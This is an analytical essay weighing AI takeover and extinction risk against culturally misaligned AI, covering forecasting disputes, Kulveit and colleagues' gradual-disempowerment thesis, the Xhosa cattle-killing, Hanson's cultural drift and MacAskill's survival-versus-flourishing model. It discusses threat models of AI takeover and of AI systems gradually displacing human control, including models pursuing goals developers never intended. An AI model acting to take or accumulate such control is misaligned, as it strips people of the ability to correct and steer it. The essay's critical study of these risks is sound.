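Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the probabilities themselves. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a reissue of an earlier essay, they argue that no validated model or method produces these numbers. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act without asking for their evidence. They say a government that imposes burdensome restrictions because of a forecast should be able to explain that forecast to the public. They don't reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

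Experts on AI also have no track record of predicting when human-level systems will arrive, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, and their answers change greatly with the wording of a question. For example, respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same chance to the automation of every occupation only by 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of how AI Impacts frames its questions about extinction, and of how speculative dangers draw attention away from present ones such as discrimination. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underestimated how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

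Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, which limits what the survey can show. Still, about 760 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, equal to nearly 4% of the 19,874 addresses on the invitation list. Even if everyone who didn't reply thought the danger was negligible, hundreds of published researchers would still take it seriously, but the typical researcher's view is much less certain.

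Consulting AI models instead of people does not solve the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the 2023 question. Their agreement with human experts is weak evidence, because the models learned from texts that included people's published estimates.

A more promising approach is to test forecasters on smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which AI models estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of humanity. Researchers can check these forecasts because the experiment could continue after a smaller disaster. Accurate forecasts would still be only indirect evidence of skill at predicting a takeover.

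This objection is a good reason to distrust any precise ranking of AI against nuclear war. But a government must decide how much to spend on safety even if it distrusts the numbers, so the objection does not justify treating the risk as zero. It also applies to anyone who ranks misaligned culture higher, since nobody has a record of predicting that kind of catastrophe either.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

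Another criticism is that the comparison with nuclear war draws attention to the wrong kind of harm. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, instead likens AI to nuclear winter, with uncertain effects that spread through global systems. It cites disinformation, polarisation and the loss of a shared sense of reality as harms that have already begun. It also warns that thinking of AI as a sudden, all-or-nothing threat could repeat some of the most dangerous habits of the nuclear arms race.

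The complaint applies to much public discussion of AI, but less clearly to the 2023 statement, which compares priorities rather than the speed of the damage. The statement also names pandemics, which spread over months. The essay is right that slow effects can be the worst part of a disaster, since famine causes most of the deaths in the largest estimates for nuclear war. But its analogy with nuclear winter also supports the opposing view, because nobody knows how to remove soot from the stratosphere, whereas people can regulate social media or stop using it. To show that cultural harm is similarly hard to reverse, a critic would have to argue that damaged public debate prevents people from repairing it.

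James Lewis criticizes the analogy from the opposite direction in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He argues that nuclear weapons are the only technology that has ever had the potential to cause existential catastrophe, and that people who fear AI are repeating a story they learned from nuclear weapons. He lists earlier alarms that proved false, including predictions of mass famine and unsustainable population growth.

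One of his examples is weaker than he suggests. He dismisses a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions because COVID-19 killed 7 million, but the World Health Organization estimates more than twice as many excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Past false alarms are also a poor guide to extinction, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. It is still fair to ask how a takeover would happen in practice, and supporters have so far answered only in outline.

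### What follows for the two kinds of cultural misalignment

On this view, cultural bias in models is an ordinary product fault. A biased model can insult people or give them bad advice, but developers can retrain it, and its users will still be alive to benefit. Although the bias ranks below extinction risks, it still deserves developers' attention, especially when some remedies are as simple as telling the model which culture to answer for. But fixing it would do little to prevent an AI takeover, because a model that follows Persian etiquette perfectly could still pursue goals its developers never intended.

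The view is harder to defend when takeover is compared with misaligned culture. Its supporters put takeover first mainly because nobody could reverse it, but the same would be true of a culture whose members could no longer notice the harm or act on it. Supporters therefore have to argue that schools, courts, elections and ordinary complaints will keep working while AI changes the culture around them, or that a takeover would probably come sooner.

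The argument about timing is strongest for people who share Hubinger's fear of extinction within a decade. It is much weaker on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, in which the median expert's estimate of the risk rises from 2% by 2050 to 5% by 2100. More than half of this century's risk therefore falls after 2050, which would give a slow cultural change at least a generation to weaken the institutions people would need to correct it.

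## The view that a culture which stops serving people is a catastrophe

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove the old limit on how badly a culture can harm its own people. They therefore doubt an assumption made by people who put extinction risks first, that a society can still correct a culture that has gone wrong. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, humanity could permanently lose its influence without losing a fight with machines.

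### Why harmful ideas used to have a limit

Kulveit and colleagues take their account of culture from evolutionary theory. People copy some beliefs, customs and works of art more than others, and change them a little as they copy. Since memory and attention are limited, ideas that spread easily crowd out ideas that don't. Jan Kulveit's example in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, a post based on a talk, is Black Forest cake. Bakers make many versions, and one may spread because it tastes better, uses local ingredients or photographs well. A recipe that was a million words long or killed the cook would not spread, because cooks could not pass it on.

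Some ideas spread because they helped the people who held them. Money and ways of settling disputes, for instance, made communities stronger, and strong communities grew. Other ideas spread by exploiting people's weaknesses or by force. But an idea that badly damaged its own community tended to disappear when that community lost out to its rivals. This set a rough limit on how much an idea could harm the people who held it, but gave outsiders little protection. Kulveit notes in his post that the worst ideologies to last have usually directed their violence at other groups.

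Earlier inventions such as the printing press changed how culture spread, but people still did the writing, choosing and believing. AI systems can write a song, recommend it, and read or summarise it for someone else. Once they do all three, an idea can spread because machines handle it easily, as with the Sydney persona. In a sillier case from Kulveit's post, Google's AI advised people in May 2024 to add glue to pizza sauce so the cheese would stay on, advice taken from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited her article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue.

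Kulveit compares this change to a virus that jumps between species. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly has little chance to infect others, which limits how deadly a successful virus can be. This limit doesn't apply when a virus lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another, because the virus can survive without the second species. In the same way, ideas that circulated mainly among AI systems could do people great harm and still spread.

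Two readers of the post found a gap in this analogy. One pointed out that most ideas do not depend on any one people, such as the Xhosa of South Africa, yet have not evolved to destroy them. The other added that an idea's independence from people is no reason to expect it to harm them. They are right that independence alone does not lead to harm, so the argument needs a further step. Kulveit provides one by saying that the likeliest danger is an idea that persuades people to spend their resources on spreading it. People's money, labour and votes would still help such an idea spread even if it no longer depended on their survival.

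The argument about speed assumes less about AI, because the harm could occur even if AI systems only competed for a human audience and never formed a separate culture. Societies took decades to learn caution about spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and Kulveit and colleagues call these learned habits "cultural antibodies". AI can produce and test new versions of a message much faster than people can learn to resist them. It could also displace customs that developed over centuries to balance competing interests, before anyone understands what those customs do.

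People would also have good reasons to let it happen. An AI companion can offer more patience and affection than most friends have time for, and AI tutors and therapists cost less than human ones. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who do without it could be at a serious disadvantage.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but lose control over where society is going, is the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs or defend their freedom. The paper describes both for the economy, culture and the state:

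| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People have money from property or state payments, but AI makes most economic decisions | AI industries outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
| Culture | Human art flourishes, but as a small part of a culture that AI mostly makes and selects | People can't understand the culture around them and serve movements that do them no good |
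| State | Elections continue, but AI drafts, interprets and enforces most laws | The state treats citizens as a nuisance or a threat and doesn't need their cooperation |

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors, and some do remarkable work, but their cultures have little influence in the states around them. The comparison makes the outcome easy to picture, but it is less useful for explaining how a culture would get there. Conquest, disease and forced assimilation pushed Indigenous cultures to the margins, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect people to adopt AI largely by choice.

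The paper does not treat this cultural outcome as obviously bad in itself. Its concern is that people who already struggle with addictive media and harmful ideologies would have even less power to steer away from them. In the absolute case, AI-made content could override people's judgement so reliably that they become a resource for someone or something else. An ideology hostile to human life could also last long enough to cause its full harm, because it would no longer need human followers. This is the most speculative part of the argument. The paper explains why such an ideology could survive, but explains much less about why AI systems would take it up.

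### How the economy and the state feed back into culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the three systems can work against people as easily as for them. A parliament could ban manipulative companions, for example, and customers could boycott the companies that make them. But for decades the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

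The economy now needs people as both workers and consumers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product. If AI did most of the work, people would have a smaller share of income and spending, and companies would have less reason to please them. The owners of AI systems would have more money for advertising, media and lobbying, and could use it to make further automation seem normal or admirable. Companies that invest heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites.

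Governments depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers and officials. Political scientists have observed that "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Taxes on AI profits could have a similar effect. Governments also influence school curricula, fund the arts and decide which kinds of speech are legal, so a government that needed its citizens less would have the means and the freedom to shape what they believed.

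Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. If the state supports everyone whose job has disappeared, those people depend on the state and have less power over it. If it polices AI-made culture to protect them, it gains control over what they hear. Giving voters more direct power would protect them from officials but make policy more vulnerable to whatever had misled them.

These pressures are real, but the argument does not show how strong they are. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a healthy democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, serve in the army and run the government, so it does not test what would happen if a state no longer did. The argument therefore depends heavily on how completely AI replaces people. If most teachers, police officers and civil servants are still human, much of the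 state's dependence on its citizens will remain.

Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own, but they cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, through effects such as pollution, resource depletion or war. This is one person's judgement, far above the survey medians for AI catastrophe, and the process he describes is mainly industrial. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for culture alone.

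### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Kulveit's historical example is a disaster of 1856 and 1857 in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. By then the Xhosa had resisted colonial expansion for nearly eighty years, and they had lost more land in the war of 1850–1853. According to South African History Online's *Cattle Killing Movement*, a new governor, Sir George Grey, was weakening their chiefs by replacing their income from court fines with colonial salaries and placing magistrates beside them.

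A ship had also brought a cattle disease, lungsickness, to the Cape in 1853. Infected animals slowly suffocated, and nothing the Xhosa tried could stop the disease. It killed more than 100,000 of their cattle, which they relied on for food, trade and marriage payments. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle.

In April 1856 a girl named Nongqawuse reported that spirits had spoken to her by a river. They said that the dead would rise if the people killed all their cattle, stopped planting and gave up witchcraft. In some versions the dead would also drive the colonists into the sea. The historian J. B. Peires argues in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1987) that the prophecy made sense at the time. Many Xhosa believed that moral pollution caused disease, so the surviving cattle could infect the pure new herds they expected. Christian missionaries had also been teaching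 the resurrection of the dead for forty years.

About 85% of Xhosa men killed their cattle and destroyed their corn over the next thirteen months. Peires estimates that they slaughtered 400,000 animals and that 40,000 people starved. At least 40,000 more left home to look for food, and more than 29,000 people had registered for work in the Cape Colony by the end of 1857. The colonial government gave almost all the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers or to its black allies.

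The belief survived several failed prophecies. When the dead did not appear on the promised day, Nongqawuse's uncle Mhlakaza announced a new date and blamed people who had kept or sold their cattle, so each failure gave believers a reason to kill more cattle. Some believers attacked the homesteads of those who refused, and some families split up.

Historians and the public still argue about the colonial role in the disaster. Grey claimed that the chiefs had planned the cattle-killing to start a war. Peires rejects this in *The Late Great Plot* (1985), arguing that we can learn a great deal about Grey from the theory but nothing about the Xhosa. He also rejects the belief, common among Xhosa people in the 1980s, that Grey had tricked their ancestors. An opinion article in Daily Maverick (2025) presents the killing as an attempt to stop lungsickness and criticises the usual account as a colonial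 story. The article is partly right, since some owners slaughtered their herds for fear of lungsickness before the prophecy, but disease control does not explain why people destroyed their corn.

There is stronger evidence that colonial rule made the Xhosa vulnerable and that Grey exploited the result. According to a worldhistory.us summary of Peires's book, British policy, especially on charity, forced survivors into migrant labour. Peires regards lungsickness as a necessary but not sufficient cause, since it spread across Africa without having the same effect elsewhere. A list of chiefs that South African History Online takes from his book supports this. Lungsickness hit the districts of all five chiefs who believed most strongly, but it also hit most of the unbelievers' districts. Several of the unbelievers, but none of the strong believers, had gained land in the frontier wars.

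Kulveit uses the Xhosa cattle-killing to illustrate how harmful ideas used to be limited by the damage they did to their believers. In this account, the prophecy ruined the people who believed it, the belief disappeared with their community, and nobody holds it today. The history only partly fits. Two earlier prophets, Nxele and Mlanjeni, had also told the Xhosa to kill some of their cattle, and the idea returned after both had failed. Peires also finds that the wider tradition of prophecy survived 1857 and "remained potent well into the twentieth century". The Xhosa survived too, and one reader of the post pointed out that they now number more than nine million.

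The specific prophecy probably died out because many believers lived to see it fail. If so, the belief ended because people learned from its failure, at a terrible cost, rather than because everyone who held it had died. Moving culture onto machines could let an idea survive the deaths of everyone who holds it, but it would not by itself stop people from learning, provided they could still see a failure and discuss it openly.

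The case is better evidence for another of Kulveit's claims, that power over institutions does not protect people whose beliefs have misled them. He thinks the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle, and he is probably right, since most of the men chose to do it.

### Memetic capture

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that this makes culture the most dangerous of the three systems. A meme, in the original sense, is an idea that spreads by imitation. In memetic capture, AI gradually takes over how communities make, choose, pass on and argue about ideas, until culture no longer mainly serves people and people no longer notice.

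Workers know when they have lost their jobs, and citizens usually know when their votes have stopped counting. But a woman who has slowly come to prefer an AI companion to her friends may feel only that her tastes have changed. She has no reason to complain or to vote for restrictions, because the change that harmed her also altered the standard she would judge it by. Sahoo concludes that governments should not wait for complaints before acting, and Kulveit predicts in a post that disempowerment will probably "feel fine".

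Almost anything can seem to confirm this argument. If people are unhappy with AI-made culture, it is harming them, and if they are happy, it has captured them. Supporters need a sign of harm that does not depend on how people feel. Sahoo proposes an index that would combine how much popular culture people make, how much of its selection they control, how often they deal with other people rather than AI, and how diverse the results are. Such an index could show that human influence was falling, but not that the fall was bad, since a country whose people loved excellent AI novels would score worse than one with dull human novels.

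Sahoo also overstates how hard cultural change is to notice. It seldom reaches everyone at once, and older people, religious minorities and foreigners can judge it by standards it has not yet changed. About 15% of Xhosa men did not take part in the cattle-killing, at some risk to themselves. If a few AI models advised most of the world, there could be fewer such dissenters, which is a good reason for Sahoo's emphasis on diversity. But *Memetic Capture* is a conceptual paper with no data of its own. It says that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust, citing only a 2014 book chapter.

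### A model of two ways to use AI

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models part of the argument. In its simulation, a way of using AI can spread because it helps each user, even though it slows the progress of the whole group. The simulation does not involve an AI with its own aims or anyone who wants to cause harm.

The simulated people learn a skill such as writing. In each generation, everyone finds the most skilled person available and tries to copy them. Most fall short, but a few do better than the person they copied, and the next generation learns from the best of these. If the best person has skill *z*, a learner's new skill comes from the following distribution:

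new skill ~ Gumbel(*z* − α, β)

A Gumbel distribution describes the best result from several attempts. The number α is the typical shortfall in copying, and β is how much the results vary. Progress depends on variation, because only an unusual result can beat the current best.

Zhong and colleagues compare people who use no AI with two kinds of user. Some use AI as a complement, for example by asking for suggestions and then writing an essay themselves. Others use it as a substitute and let it write most of the essay. They assume that both uses reduce the shortfall and the variation, but that substitution reduces them more. In the main comparison, complementary use reduces α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitution halves both.

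For *N* learners, the expected best result is *z* − α + β(ln *N* + 0.577). Suppose there are 1,000 learners and that, without AI, α is 5 and β is 1. These two starting values are illustrative, but the reductions come from the paper.

| Use of AI | α | β | Average learner, compared with *z* | Best of 1,000, compared with *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | 4 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
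| Substitute | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

The average learner does best by letting AI do the work, but the record then rises less than half as fast as it does with complementary use. In the simulation, the group that let AI do the work was ahead at first, but the group that adopted complementary use overtook it after 18 generations.

People in the model also copy each other's way of using AI, and are more likely to copy someone with greater skill. When everyone mixes freely, this leads the whole population to substitution. Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people into three groups that mostly kept to themselves. One began without AI, one with 10% complementary users and one with 10% substitute users. This separation gave the group with complementary users time to build up its advantage, and the other groups eventually copied it. In this example, 85% of contacts were within a group.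 But when they varied this share over repeated runs with slightly different settings, complementary use won only when more than about 90% of contacts were within a group.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has properly validated the learning model they build on. They also note that AI might speed up learning enough for culture to reach a very high level before stalling, or that better AI might restore the missing variation. Their model assumes that AI never invents anything, which is increasingly doubtful. It measures skill, not welfare, and even its worst case is slower progress rather than ruin. So it supports the claim that sensible individual choices can add up to a collective loss, but provides no evidence that the loss would be catastrophic.

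### Hanson's cultural drift

The finding that boundaries between groups can protect good practices resembles an argument that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made in *Beware Cultural Drift*, a 2024 essay in the magazine Quillette. Hanson's argument doesn't depend on AI.

Hanson distinguishes between habits that individuals can vary and norms that a whole society has to share. A company can try a new accounting method, and others can copy it if it works. Nobody can test a society's ideas about when to marry or what counts as a successful life this way, because these depend on what everyone else thinks. In his view, such norms stayed healthy mainly because cultures with bad ones shrank or collapsed, while cultures with better ones grew.

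This process works only if there are many separate cultures, they often fail, and each changes slowly enough for selection to keep up. Hanson thinks the modern world no longer meets any of these conditions. A few centuries ago there were thousands of fairly isolated peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war often destroyed the weaker ones. Educated people across the world now share many of the same norms, and peace and wealth keep nearly every society going whatever its norms are. Social movements can also change those norms within a generation. He calls the result cultural drift, by analogy with a species that keeps mutating after natural selection has stopped removing harmful mutations.

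Hanson's main example is falling fertility. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its size, but South Korea had 0.72 in 2023. At that rate, 100 people would have about 34 children and 12 grandchildren. Hanson blames norms such as longer education, later marriage and more demanding standards of parenting. He expects a shrinking world population to slow innovation, and small religious communities with many children, such as the Amish, to make up much of the future population. Cultural selection would then return, but many things that modern societies value would be lost.

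Kulveit and colleagues cite Hanson and agree with him that competition between societies has removed some harmful ideas in the past. He thinks this check has already largely failed, while they argue that AI could weaken it. They describe the danger he sees as catastrophic but not necessarily existential. Hanson thinks selection has become too weak, but they think that in a culture run by AI it could be stronger than ever and favour whatever spreads well among machines. He would like more variety and competition between cultures, whereas they fear that competition will force companies and states to hand more decisions to AI.

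Hanson also judges cultures by whether their norms help them survive and grow, while Kulveit and colleagues judge them by whether they give people what they want. If a couple want one child, have one and never regret it, their choice is part of a maladaptive trend in Hanson's terms, but in the terms of *Gradual Disempowerment* the culture has served them well. Low fertility would count as misaligned culture only where people have fewer children than they want, perhaps because housing costs too much or employers punish parents. Cultural drift and misaligned culture therefore overlap, but either can occur without the other.

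An obvious reply to Hanson is that people can correct errors without waiting for a society to fail. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that culture, unlike biological evolution, is reflective, since people can criticise it, teach it differently and deliberately promote other values. For example, scientists showed that smoking caused cancer, governments taxed and restricted it, and the share of American adults who smoke has fallen by more than two-thirds since the 1960s.

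This reply works best where people agree on the goal and can measure the harm. Almost everyone wants to avoid lung cancer, but people disagree about how many children a society should have, and the effects take generations to appear. Noticing a problem is also easier than solving it. South Korea's government has spent heavily on raising the birth rate for about twenty years, with limited success. Science and debate still make Hanson's prediction much less certain than his analogy with mutation suggests, because mutations occur regardless of their effects, while people can at least try to foresee the effects of cultural changes. Relying on AI for the research and debate as well would threaten this safeguard.

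### Whether the danger is only misaligned AI or concentrated power

Some critics doubt that gradual disempowerment adds anything new. They argue that AI systems that did what people wanted would not create a culture that harmed people, and that if the systems obeyed only a few billionaires or politicians, the problem would be tyranny.

One reader of Kulveit's post, who lives in Belgium, objected that even if his labour became worthless, he would have savings and dividends, the police would protect him from robbers and robots, and voters would remove a government that let the unemployed starve. For things to go badly wrong, someone would have to overthrow the government or cancel elections, and people who worry about AI have long discussed takeovers and coups.

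Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies can drift away from what people want even if every AI system follows its instructions. A companion app can give a lonely user the attention he asks for, a publisher's AI can find the stories readers click on, and a ministry's AI can draft laws faster than officials can read them. People then spend less time with each other and understand less of how they are governed.

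They also doubt that power would stay with the people who officially held it. Owners who insisted on checking every decision would lose business to rivals who did not, and the work could become too fast and complex to check. Property may not protect them much either. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

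The reply to the first objection succeeds if an aligned AI system is one that carries out instructions. It is weaker if an aligned system would also protect its users' long-term interests, because such a system could warn them that they were losing touch with their friends, or help millions of them agree on limits that none could set alone. Kulveit and colleagues nearly concede this when they list AI delegates that faithfully represent people among their possible remedies.

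The critics are right that many of the worst scenarios are cases of concentrated power. A state that uses AI to crush protest and ignore its citizens is a dictatorship, however it arose. The distinctive case is one in which elections continue, the police do their job and people give up their influence willingly. Kulveit's examples include people who come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs and give the systems their wealth, and people who retreat into pleasant simulations and stop caring about the real world.

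The Belgian reader thinks this would be a poor use of resources but hardly a special crisis, since people already waste much of what they have. That view is reasonable for private choices, which other people need not copy, but much less convincing for a choice that binds everyone, such as a vote to give AI systems property rights or political power, because the people who later regretted it might no longer be able to undo it.

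## The view that the values of the future matter more than survival

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found the effective altruism movement, argues in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that humanity could avoid both extinction and disempowerment, and reach a future that is pleasant by today's standards, yet still miss out on most of what it could have achieved. He puts improving such a future in "the same ballpark of priority" as preventing a catastrophe and doesn't claim that it matters more, though he thinks far more value is at stake in improving the future.

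### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill splits the expected value of the future into two factors. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that makes the future nearly worthless. Flourishing (F) is the average value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best future it could realistically reach.

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

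The *Supplement*, a technical companion from Forethought, the research organisation that published the series, defines the best feasible future more exactly, as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. A future is nearly worthless if its value differs from zero by no more than 0.1% of the best feasible future's value. MacAskill lists permanent disempowerment, along with extinction, as a failure to survive, so what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment would probably count as one. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify, because such a future might be worth a good deal more than nothing.

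If people removed all risk of a worthless future, they would gain (1 − S) × F. If they made sure that any future they survived to see was the best feasible one, they would gain S × (1 − F). MacAskill's example, which he says is close to his own views, sets S at 0.8 and F at 0.1:

Solving survival: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future

Solving flourishing: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72%

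The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole 20% risk. The ratio depends heavily on the starting values. The last row of this table is an added illustration, and the other rows use values from MacAskill and Forethought.

| S | F | Gain from solving survival | Gain from solving flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
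| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |

More is at stake in flourishing than in survival whenever S is greater than F. In a reply to readers of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill pointed out that with F at 10%, the risk of catastrophe would have to reach 90% for the two stakes to be equal. With the same F, someone who gives humanity only a 50% chance of surviving AI would still find nine times as much at stake in flourishing as in survival. The argument therefore depends much more on a low F than on a high S.

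These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. In MacAskill's example, raising F by one percentage point would be worth eight times as much as raising S by one point, not 36 times.

MacAskill also thinks that preventing a catastrophe may save a worse-than-average future, because a world that needs rescuing is probably badly run in other ways. Forethought illustrates this with invented numbers for two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run one, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. Average F is 10%, but if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they have saved has an expected value of 1.9%, about a fifth of the average. However, a near miss can also improve a society. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962,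 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments and agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground.

### Why MacAskill thinks Flourishing is low

MacAskill thinks a peaceful world without poverty or disease might be only slightly better than the present, compared with the best futures people could achieve. He calls such a world a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its most obvious faults and with plenty of what people now want. A figure of 10% seems strangely low to anyone who has this kind of world in mind.

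In the full series, *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and the philosopher Fin Moorhouse compare reaching an excellent future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew could succeed because the island is large and close, because they navigate well, or because they send out several small boats and only some need to arrive. Similarly, many futures might be nearly as good as the best one. If few are, society might still come to agree on the right moral view and act on it, or a minority who held that view might bargain with everyone else for much of what they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that few futures are nearly as good as the best one, and that neither agreement nor bargaining is likely to lead to one of them.

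One of their reasons is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that one serious mistake could lose most of it. Suppose it depends on five things, such as how people treat animals, how they share the resources of space, and what rights they give to any digital minds that can suffer. If a society reached 60% of the best possible result on each, multiplying the scores would give a future worth only about 8% of the best. If the scores should be averaged instead, the future would be worth 60%, and with S at 0.8 the ratio would fall from 36 to less than 3. Much of the case for a low F therefore depends on whether success in one respect can make up for failure in another.

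History makes moral mistakes on this scale more plausible. Many people in slave-owning societies saw nothing seriously wrong with slavery, and later generations may judge factory farming as harshly as we now judge slavery. MacAskill's argument bears on misaligned culture because a culture that discourages people from questioning its customs would make such mistakes harder to find.

### The same arithmetic for a cultural harm

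MacAskill doesn't estimate the cost of cultural misalignment. The calculation that follows adapts his model as an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a probability *q* of a harmful cultural change. The change removes a share *d* of the future's value for a share *t* of the future's course. If value is spread evenly over time, the expected loss is:

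S × F × *q* × *d* × *t*

An extra extinction risk of *p* lowers S by that amount, so it costs *p* × F. The two losses are equal when:

*p* = *q* × *d* × *t* × S

F appears on both sides and cancels out, so people who disagree about how good the future will be can still use the formula.

Take a 10% chance of a change that makes the future a tenth less valuable, with S at 0.8. If the change is permanent, *t* is 1:

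*p* = 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points

A permanent cultural harm of this fairly modest size would therefore matter more than the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons, for which the median forecasts in the 2022 tournament were 0.55% among experts and 0.074% among superforecasters. It would matter slightly less than the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens, which the experts put at 1%. The comparison somewhat overstates the relative importance of the cultural harm, because those forecasts cover only extinction.

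If the same change lasts for only a thousandth of the future, *t* is 0.001:

*p* = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.000008, or 0.0008 percentage points

This is one chance in 125,000, about a ninetieth of the superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, a thousandth of that time is a thousand years, so the harm could outlast any modern state and still count for very little.

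The result depends mainly on how long the change lasts, because *q* and *d* cannot go above 1 unless the culture makes the future worse than no future at all. A change lasting a thousandth of the future would equal an extinction risk of only 0.08 percentage points, even if it were certain to happen and destroyed all value while it lasted. That is a tenth of the figure for the permanent change, which was unlikely and removed only a tenth of the value. With *q* and *d* at 0.1, the harm would have to last for about 9% of the future to equal the superforecasters' nuclear figure, and about 69% to equal the experts'.

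Cultural bias in AI models ranks low in this comparison because developers replace their models every few months. It could matter on this scale only if it changed people's norms and the new norms outlived the models. A misaligned culture could rank with nuclear war if it became locked in.

Many people will find it absurd to give a thousand years of ruin so little weight. The weight is small because every future century is counted equally, and someone who cares mainly about people alive today would need a different comparison.

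### Why the ratio of 36 does not apply to culture

MacAskill's 72% covers the whole gap between an average surviving future and the best feasible one. Cultural misalignment is only part of that gap, which also includes poor use of resources in other solar systems, bad laws for digital minds and honest errors about what makes a life good. In his example, the permanent cultural harm described above would reduce the value of the future by 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.08% of the value of the best feasible future. That is 1/900 of the 72%, and 1/25 of the 2% that people would gain by solving survival.

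Culture's real share could be much larger. If a healthier culture could raise F from 10% to 50%, it would add 32% of the best feasible value, 16 times the gain from ensuring survival. Nobody knows whether any cultural change could do this, so neither 0.08% nor 32% is an estimate of what is at stake.

The two ideas also differ in how they judge success. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether a culture gives people what they want, while MacAskill asks how good the outcome is for everyone whose welfare counts. If a contented society kept millions of suffering digital minds as servants, its culture might serve its human members well, but MacAskill would still count most of the society's potential as lost.

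### The 2025 debate on the EA Forum

Five months before MacAskill published the series, users of the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, debated a similar question during *Existential Choices Debate Week* (17–23 March 2025). They voted on whether extra work would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction than by improving the futures in which "we" survive. *Best of*, the organisers' round-up, shows the final vote as a picture and gives no totals. Tremlett (2025) collected comments from voters in *Discussion Thread*, where more people argued against prioritising the prevention of extinction than for it.

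This is weak evidence for MacAskill's view. The voters chose to take part, and most belonged to or followed a movement that he helped to found. The wording also confused people. "We" meant all intelligent life that began on Earth, so if AI killed everyone and built a lasting civilisation of its own, that did not count as extinction. MacAskill pointed out during the debate that most work on AI safety would therefore count as improving the future. Owen Cotton-Barratt, for example, opposed the statement even though he thinks existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. Another participant, William Kiely, ignored the definition and voted for preventing extinction. Someone who feared an AI takeover most could have voted either way, and we can infer almost nothing about people's views on culture from their votes for better futures.

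In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva thought the Forum should not have held the debate at all, because arguing in public about whether to trade extinction against other losses would alienate possible allies, when most work on existential risk helps prevent both. This is a fair complaint about nuclear diplomacy or AI safety, but some work mainly serves one aim, so there are still choices to make. Building shelters helps people survive but does little to improve their values, while research on the moral status of digital minds improves values but does little for survival.

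### Whether anyone can improve the far future

Several participants in the debate accepted that more is at stake in making the future better than in ensuring survival, but doubted that anyone could make it better. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view. Preventing a war keeps humanity alive whatever people later believe, whereas a campaign to improve a society's values might achieve nothing, or its effects might fade within a generation.

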